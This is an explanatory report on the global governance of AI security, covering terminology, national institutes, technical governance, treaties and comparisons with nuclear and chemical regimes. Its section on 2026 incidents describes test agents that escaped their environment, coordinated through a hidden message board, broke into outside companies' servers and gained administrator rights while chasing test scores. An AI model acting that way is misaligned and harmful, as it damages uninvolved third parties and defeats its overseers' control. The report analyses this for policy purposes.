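# The global governance of AI security

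## What do "AI security" and its global governance mean?

AI security means protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from theft and attack, and protecting people and states from dangerous misuse of AI and from AI that acts outside human control. Its global governance consists of the rules, institutions and technical tools that states, companies and international bodies use to try to provide that protection across borders. Governments, engineers and translators still use "security" and "safety" in different ways, sometimes within a single document, and the name of a government office does not reliably indicate what it does.

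### What the term covers

In its narrowest sense, AI security means protecting AI systems themselves, which is close to ordinary computer security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a hospital, where an attacker might poison a diagnostic system's training data so that it gives wrong diagnoses, or might steal patient records.

Preventing misuse is a different task because the danger comes from the user, and the system may work as its maker intended. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the UK government listed cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse and the development of chemical and biological weapons among the uses it feared.

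*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, for example one that copies itself to other computers after its operators order it to shut down. This can happen without anyone intending harm. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer (2025) analysed in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for such extreme situations.

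Remedies for one of these problems often do nothing for the others. Guarding a data centre well stops thieves, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from getting help with malicious software. Screening customers, in turn, doesn't help operators who cannot stop their own system.

Military use of AI, in weapons or to choose targets, is a fourth subject with its own diplomacy, including the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It counts as AI security in this report only where an institution deals with it alongside theft, misuse and loss of control.

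### The working vocabulary

A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model's outputs fit its training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, including someone who stole them. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run a model, often measured in total arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that used more than a set amount of compute.

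A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and an *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In an evaluation of cyberattack skills by Britain's AI Security Institute, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

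A company can also come close to matching a rival's model without access to its weights. It can do this through *distillation*, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, such as the answers to several hundred thousand questions. An *AI agent* carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. If told to repair a program, it might search the code, write a change, run the tests and try again. *Dual use* describes anything that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. For example, knowledge of how a virus spreads can help both vaccine designers and terrorists.

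*Verification* means checking that a state or company does what it has agreed to do, for example by comparing the number of chips in a data centre with the number its owner declared. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. If somebody hijacked a self-driving car and it crashed, that would probably qualify, but states have not agreed on a definition.

### Safety and security

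Lin and colleagues distinguish *AI safety* from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's capacity to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental errors. But an enemy who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. The altered message may look the same in both cases, but the different causes require different tools. Similarly, a self-driving car may cope well with ordinary traffic and still let a hacker disable its brakes, while a medical system that nobody can break into may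 give biased diagnoses.

Safety and security are hard to separate when a model tells a user how to make a weapon. If a chemistry student asks an innocent question and the model volunteers a recipe for a nerve agent, nobody intended harm, and the fault is one of safety. If an attacker words a prompt to get round the model's refusals, a technique known as jailbreaking, Lin and colleagues would call that a security breach. But somebody with bad intentions may get the recipe just by asking. The intent is then malicious, yet nobody has attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations, and the person in danger is neither the user nor the developer. Lin and colleagues put chatbots' harmful instructions under safety and the deliberate misuse of chatbots under security, and accept that misuse often lies at the intersection of the two.

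Others classify the same case differently. Specialists interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that security means protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoning, while weapons instructions would come under a broad definition of safety. The British government classifies such instructions as a security issue. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still defined both terms inconsistently.

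The choice of word can also influence policy. In a 2025 commentary for ORF Middle East, Siddharth Yadav argues that governments can regulate for security quickly by enforcing existing cybersecurity and data protection rules, whereas safety rules such as the European Union's AI Act take years of consultation. This is plausible for model theft, but much less so for weapons instructions or loss of control, which cybersecurity law was not written to address.

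### One Chinese word for both

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and context shows which one a speaker means. Sheehan and Singer explain that the word also covers more than "AI safety" usually does abroad, from the cybersecurity of models to the control of politically sensitive content. Translators have to choose between the two English words. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's paper gives the title as "AI Security White Paper". The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued in 2024, uses "safety" in its English title but lists "equal emphasis on development and security" among its first principles.

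Observers disagree about how far people who use the same word share the same concerns. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on what its English version calls "AI safety and security". Singer took the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville disputes this in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), pointing to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released three months after the pledge. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Ten of the seventeen signatories helped draft them.

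Colville gives strong evidence of what Chinese regulators put first, but does not show that their other concerns are a pretence. Framework 2.0, published after Colville wrote, discusses both loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A joint declaration on *anquan* might therefore address concerns that both sides share and still commit its Chinese signatories to content controls that the English-speaking signatories did not have in mind.

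### The institutes change their names

An *AI security institute* is a government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said that its work "won't change". Some countries' institutes have quite different names. China's counterpart, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) has described, is called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

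Critics found those two statements hard to reconcile. When Rishi Sunak founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told The Independent in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the change risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed, and asked who would now deal with them. Kyle (2025) partly answered that question ten days after the announcement, in a letter to a parliamentary committee which said that other programmes in the department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would handle bias. In the same letter he also addressed loss of control, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

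Despite its narrower name, the institute has worked on more than weapons and hacking, and has published a large study of how conversational AI persuades people. But dealing with social harms seems to have become mainly the job of ministers. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, speaking as minister for AI, cited the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Birtwistle was concerned with a different kind of harm, such as a biased decision about a loan or a benefit claim.

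In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name without adding "security". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name.

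The centre's duties include something for each of them. It still had to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That second duty is odd for a safety body and significant for global governance.

The centre's name has since changed again. In September 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would call AI "super intelligence" and rejected international control of it, according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

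### Technical governance

A government needs the means to carry out its AI policy, whatever name it gives that policy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines *technical AI governance* as the technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. It defines governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The tools can show where a rule is needed, help officials compare possible rules, or make a rule enforceable. Policymakers lacked such tools when they took up watermarks, hidden signals that mark AI-generated content, and it was still unclear whether existing methods could deliver what they wanted.

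Reuel and colleagues sort the field into six capacities. The first four in the table apply separately to data, compute, models and deployed systems, and the last two apply to all of these together.

| Capacity | What it allows | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding out what a system can do and what harm it may cause | Making evaluations reliable |
| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and data without unacceptable loss of privacy | Opening models to third parties |
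| Verification | Checking claims about a system or its development | Confirming where a chip is |
| Security | Protecting a system's components from unauthorised access, use or tampering | Preventing the theft of models |
| Operationalisation | Turning laws and principles into technical requirements | Translating policy goals into standards |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and spreads | Predicting future developments |

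"Security" in this scheme is close to the narrow meaning of protecting systems, but it also includes models that resist malicious modification and methods for detecting dual-use capabilities while a model is running. Reuel and colleagues distinguish the whole field from safety research because the field does not aim to improve AI systems directly. For example, a method for proving that a developer ran the tests it promised gives a regulator evidence to act on, but does not by itself make a model safer.

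The capacities can also interfere with each other. Wide access for outside researchers may conflict with keeping a model secure, and hardware that lets a regulator see the training of a very large model could also let a government spy on people who use their chips legitimately. Reuel and colleagues describe many of the tools as hypothetical and do not claim that all of them are feasible.

*Frontier* can refer to the most capable models or to problems that still lack established methods, and the two meanings do not always coincide. Guards and locks can control who enters the building that houses a frontier model, but evaluation is a frontier problem even for quite modest models. Reuel and colleagues called parts of it "more an art than a science", and a year later Sheehan and Singer still judged the science of measurement immature in China and elsewhere. An open-weight model some months behind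 the most capable ones can pose a harder problem than they do, because its developer cannot recall the copies and nobody has a dependable way to stop users from retraining them, yet a law that covers only the most capable models would not apply to it.

### Treaties, standards, commitments and forums

International instruments differ in whom they bind and in what happens after a breach. A *treaty*, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. Other instruments, such as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, advise states without binding them. The World Internet Conference includes both texts in a survey of global efforts. A treaty's strength depends on its wording and on the means of checking that its parties comply.

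A *standard* is an agreed specification of how to do something, such as how to test a model or label its output. It is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a large customer makes it compulsory. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has remained guidance. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its non-binding framework into binding standards much faster. Within four months of the framework's first version, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. A company must meet the Cyberspace Administration's standards to launch a model legally in China, so technical standards there can have more force than many treaties.

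With a *voluntary commitment*, a company or state promises to do something and risks mainly its reputation if it does not. The Chinese companies' 2024 pledge is one example. Another is the safety pact that President Trump presented after meeting the heads of American AI companies (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Yadav calls such promises "pinky-promises" and doubts that they will hold against commercial and geopolitical pressure.

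A *forum* is a place to talk. It may produce a common text, but participants have no duty to accept it. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. The British government said it offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance. Neither country broke any rule by refusing, and the states that signed took on no legal obligation.

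## Why has AI security become an international problem?

AI security has become an international problem because frontier models can now do serious damage, the damage can reach people in other countries, and no government has authority over every developer whose failure might hurt its citizens. Even if a state makes its own developers guard and test their models well, its people will still be exposed to any developer abroad that does neither.

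Damage from AI can cross borders. Websites in Helsinki and Oxford run on the same programming language, so a flaw in that language exposes both. An AI agent with internet access can reach a server on another continent as easily as one nearby. Stolen or downloaded model weights work as well abroad as at home, and an engineered pathogen would spread with travellers. But a developer's safeguards, such as training its model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring what its agents do, protect people everywhere from that developer's model and not from other developers' models.

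### A worked example

Suppose five developers, each in a different country, train frontier models, and each has a 2% chance per year of a failure serious enough to harm people everywhere. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how separate risks combine. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five avoid such a failure for a year is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 9.6%.

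If four of the governments impose strict rules and their developers cut the risk to 0.5% each, the total falls to 3.9%. About half of that comes from the fifth developer, which has changed nothing. Even if the other four eliminated their risk, the total would still be 2%.

| Yearly risk of each developer | Chance of at least one serious failure in a year |
|---|---|
| All five at 2% | 9.6% |
| One at 0.5%, four at 2% | 8.2% |
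| Four at 0.5%, one at 2% | 3.9% |
| All five at 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Four at 0.5%, one at 7.8% | 9.6% |

A government that acts alone lowers the total risk only from 9.6% to 8.2%, and its own companies bear the whole burden while the other four countries share the benefit. Each government therefore has some reason to wait for the others. It may also fear that strict rules will slow its developers down while a rival's developers catch up. The last row of the table shows that if the fifth developer takes advantage of the others' caution by rushing, the total returns to 9.6% once that developer's own risk reaches 7.8%.

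Four governments acting without the fifth still removed well over half of the yearly risk, so the example does not justify waiting until everyone agrees. The difference also grows over time. If the yearly figures stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one failure would be about 64% with no new rules, 33% with four countries acting and 22% with all five.

Real developers are less independent than the calculation assumes. They use much of the same software and copy one another's methods, so a single hidden flaw could affect several of them at once. The chance of at least one failure in a year would then be lower than 9.6%, but the chance of several would be higher. The example also assumes that every failure harms everyone, but many AI failures do not. If a bank's model wrongly refuses loans, the harm mostly stays in the countries where the bank lends, and their regulators can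 deal with it. How far the argument applies depends on how many failures reach outsiders, and there is some evidence on that from 2026.

### Harm that has already happened

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. To find out what its models could do, OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

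The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server during training. Over the following weeks, that server became a message board. By late May an agent had also reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both at the time, but the people who dealt with the server's outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They repaired the server, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and were online again.

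Over the next few days they got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face. There they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Others gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another internal model, in a separate test run, found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator rights.

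Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents with the break-in a day later. It notified Hugging Face and made its involvement public on 21 July.

Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They were looking for ways to pass the test, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer but carried on for days because they had read a false claim that the grader would also check how they had found it. The intrusion did not improve their scores. A few agents declined to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a different agent posted the word "GO".

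The damage was limited. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the intruder. Most of them failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical review, pointed out that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a mode that only simulates the result. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It was able to stop the tests and lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible, so the loss of control over some agents was temporary.

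OpenAI later reported that with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100. It also reported that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, though the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day. If OpenAI's figures are right, they support the argument about borders, because Hugging Face's security depended partly on whether another company had turned on a monitor, a decision in which Hugging Face had no say.

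Both companies are American, so a single government had authority over them. But if the servers had belonged to a company in Seoul or São Paulo, the agents could have reached them in the same way, and the victim's government would have had no power over the tests. OpenAI also largely decided for itself how to respond. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results, on the latest models it meant to release. At the end of August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

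The PHP flaws of October 2026 crossed borders within a day. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The two flaws, both more than a decade old, could let a stranger run commands on a website's server. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had seen the first signs of one of them in 2024, but the volunteers and staff who maintain the language could not agree on a fix and knew of no practical way to exploit it. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day.

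The maintainers then prepared a fix in confidence and gave it to large web hosts before publishing it on 21 October. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Finland suspended online government services, the Dutch cybersecurity agency temporarily shut its own site, and Oxford City Council's website went down as a precaution, according to *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (Xinhua, 2026).

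Probably many attackers tried to exploit the flaws and few succeeded. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October and described mass activity soon after the release. Nine days after the release, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, wrote that the feared wave of mass break-ins had not come. Whittaker credits the confidential preparation and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. The danger had not passed, however. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the fix.

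In this case, AI mainly helped defenders find the flaws. Amazon saw some attackers exploiting them before the release, but Whittaker could not tell whether those attackers had stolen the details or found the flaws themselves, and there is no evidence that they used AI. The clearest harm came from operators interrupting public services as a precaution. An earlier case comes closer to showing how an AI discovery can lead to an attack. In July 2026, Adam Kues of the firm Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model to find a chain of flaws in WordPress, a popular program for building websites. CyberInsider reported that attackers were soon exploiting them on sites that had not yet installed the fix. People may well have found such flaws without AI, but AI shortens the time they have to repair them.

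The repair work was also international, though nobody had planned it. A German public agency paid for PHP's 2024 security audit, and a French firm carried it out. American companies supplied much of the AI later used to discover how serious the problem was. The small team that had to fix it was also working through more than a hundred invalid or duplicate reports. Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, called for "a new shared playbook" among maintainers, researchers, companies and governments.

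### What models have shown they can do

Other evidence comes from tests that harmed nobody. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. Future quantum computers could break most signature schemes now in use, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been holding an open competition for replacements. HAWK had reached the third round.

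Experts had examined HAWK for two years without noticing a mathematical symmetry that the model found using about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing. The discovery effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking the smallest version had seemed to require about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, and the new attack cut that to 2<sup>38</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but restoring the original level of security would require keys twice as large, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it from the competition, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026).

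The attack harmed nobody because no one was using HAWK to protect real systems, and the competition exists to find such weaknesses. Wetmore therefore considers the episode good news. It is still strong evidence of AI capability. The researcher who guided the model had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, and a criminal group, let alone a government, could afford the $100,000. Many other countries also use NIST's standards, so an undiscovered weakness in one of them would affect systems well beyond the United States.

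Anthropic also found that checking a result could take longer than producing it. The model spent a week developing an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that the attack was correct. If that pattern holds, attackers, who only need an attack to work, could move faster than defenders, who have to understand it. According to the company, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

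The evidence on biological misuse is harder to interpret. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that general-purpose models could already give expert-level laboratory instructions. It also noted that several developers had added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

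When a developer cannot rule out a danger, that reflects the limits of its tests as much as the abilities of its model. Written tests can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but someone who wants to make a weapon must also obtain materials, keep cultures alive and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. The review acknowledged that it is hard to judge how much these practical barriers still hold people back. The case for precaution therefore rests less on demonstrated harm than on how severe and widespread the harm could be. An outbreak could reach countries that had no part in developing the model.

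### What remains a forecast

Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel on the safety report, at which Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a notable change since the previous year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts that Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), on 1 July. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quoted the report's finding that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". On 11 July, OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

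That sequence gives the experts' warnings some credibility, but it does not confirm all of them. The panel also warned, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters, that nothing guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will. The incidents of 2026 were serious, but none came near a catastrophe, and they give no basis for estimating how likely one is. The panel described the difficulty this creates for governments, which need solid evidence to regulate well even though that evidence is slow to catch up with the technology.

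OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. The company has a motive for saying so, since the prediction makes its own failure look like a problem for the whole industry. But British tests also support the prediction, because they found that open-weight models are only a short time behind closed ones at cyberattacks. If that gap stays short, people in any country will soon be able to download models with similar skills and run them without monitoring. The fifth developer in the worked example would then be a large and changing group of users whom no regulator could list.

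### The objection to calling it security

Some scholars accept that AI is dangerous but object to treating it as a security matter. In the process they call *securitization*, a government or other influential speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival, declares it urgent, and asks the public to accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that this can succeed whether or not the threat is real, as long as people are persuaded.

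Researchers studied 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found two ways of talking about danger. Writers using *threat* language name an enemy and call for exceptional measures. Those using *risk* language describe conditions that might lead to harm and call for precautions, usually through regulation. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. About 11% of the passages the researchers coded in that report were about militarization and 3% were about regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under 2% were about militarization and 20% were about regulation.

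Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells fear that threat language can justify secrecy and let officials bypass normal decision-making. They also fear it can draw money and attention away from other public needs, a concern that critics of the British institute raised when it dropped bias from its remit. Their main fear is that it can feed an AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to speed up development of AI as capable as people across most tasks. Rivals in such a race have reason to take less care and to distrust agreements. In an extreme case, one state might attack another's data centres to stop it from winning.

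The study's word counts from 25 texts show how officials and experts talk, but not whether the talk caused the policies that followed. The two documents compared above came from bodies with different jobs, as the researchers point out, and a commission on national security can be expected to write about adversaries. Since all the texts are American, they reveal little about how other governments discuss AI.

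Another reply, harder to make when Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells finished their article in June 2025, is that some of the threats are now documented. Agents have broken into a company that had nothing to do with their task, and an AI model has weakened a cryptographic scheme that had passed two years of expert review. Because these events have happened, someone who calls them security problems in 2026 cannot fairly be accused of inventing an emergency to gain power.

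This answers the charge of exaggeration but doesn't show that exceptional measures are needed. Ordinary work did the most to limit the damage in 2026: software updates, better monitoring, published incident reports and open competition among cryptographers. Secrecy was useful during the ten weeks in which PHP's maintainers prepared their fix, and leaks in the last two days made their task harder, but they needed more staff and money, not emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a similar point about rules that oblige developers to report their training runs and test results. Governments already require similar reporting from drug companies and aircraft makers without declaring an emergency.

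Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to use the language of risk and, in time, to handle AI through normal policymaking. They admit that risk language has drawbacks too, because it can make people feel permanently insecure. They also accept that a state acting purely for its own security may protect others. A state that requires developers to limit what their models reveal about biology, or synthetic DNA suppliers to screen orders more strictly, makes a biological attack harder everywhere. Requiring its companies to guard their model weights against a rival's spies also keeps the weights from terrorists.

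In the worked example, measures of this kind take a developer from 2% to 0.5%, and other countries benefit whatever the motive. A crash programme to beat a rival instead pushes the rival's developer, and perhaps the state's own, towards the 7.8% that cancels out everyone else's efforts. Governments can defend both policies in the name of national security, so other countries can learn very little from that label alone about whether a policy will make them safer.

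## How does AI differ from nuclear, chemical and cyber technology as a thing to govern?

Anyone who can read a model's weights can copy them, which is impossible with uranium or nerve gas. An AI agent, unlike ordinary malicious software, can also take harmful steps that nobody chose. Most other differences between AI and older dangerous technologies are differences of degree. They still matter because people who design rules for AI tend to borrow from nuclear safeguards, the ban on chemical weapons, or the United Nations norms for cyberspace.

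### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every member without nuclear weapons must accept these checks, called *safeguards*. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

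Much of the work is bookkeeping. A plant's operator measures the stock at the start of a period, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a measurement of the stock at the end. Suppose a fuel plant starts with 300 kg of enriched uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should hold 320 kg. If the operator measures only 318 kg, inspectors want to know where the other 2 kg went.

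The explanation may be innocent, since some uranium sticks inside pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate the amount. But someone could exploit that uncertainty by removing small quantities that look like measurement error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists this among known concealment methods, along with using dummy fuel elements and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection.

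The agency decides how thoroughly to inspect using a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The agency also estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore visit more often where the material could be made into bomb components sooner.

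Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these figures as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically underfunded. The threshold therefore depends partly on budgets, even in the nuclear regime, which is the most physical of the three.

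Bookkeeping covers only what a state declares. To look for undeclared activity, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can find microscopic particles of uranium and tell from their isotopes whether anyone has enriched the uranium. The agency gained wider powers to look for hidden activity after 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while passing its routine inspections. An *additional protocol*, which the agency's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and access in the states that accept it. The IAEA counted 144 such states in mid-2025, out of 191 with safeguards agreements.

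These tools can expose a programme long after it has ended. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that Iran still had no credible explanation for nuclear material and activities at three undeclared locations, which had been part of a secret programme until the early 2000s.

But all of these methods require access. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported in November that the only inspections of the previous quarter had taken place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile, dated 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg. If all of that were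 enriched to 60%, the highest level Iran had produced in quantity, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is.

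States can also leave the NPT, as North Korea did in 2003, three years before it tested a bomb. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only voluntarily and can withdraw material from them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the IAEA model to AI, because the leading AI developers are in those two countries.

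### The ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, has watched states destroy their stockpiles and inspects the civilian chemical industry for signs that anyone is making new ones.

Many of the chemicals used for weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is used to make both inks and mustard gas, and plastics manufacturers use phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so that any toxic chemical counts unless its owner holds it for a permitted use, in a type and quantity that fit that use. It also lists chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry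 needs them. Companies that handle more than set amounts report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW, and inspectors visit some of the plants.

The Chemical Weapons Convention depends on companies cooperating, on states being willing to give up a whole class of weapon, and on members accusing one another. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere on another member's territory at short notice, and the other has no right to refuse. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser risks finding nothing and being inspected in return.

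By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had eliminated every declared chemical weapon, more than 72,000 tonnes. The convention's weak point is undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a town in 2017. Chlorine is not on the convention's schedules of controlled chemicals because people need it to purify water. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that was also missing from the schedules. The convention already covered Novichok because it defines chemical weapons by their purpose, and members added the agent to the schedules in 2019.

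### Norms for cyberspace

In cyber policy, the UN has convened diplomats and experts to agree on how states should behave. There is no inspectorate and no stockpile to count. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) describes six groups of governmental experts, the first of which began in 2003, and a later working group open to every member state. The most important results were a consensus that international law applies in cyberspace and eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure and should help one another investigate criminal and terrorist use of computers.

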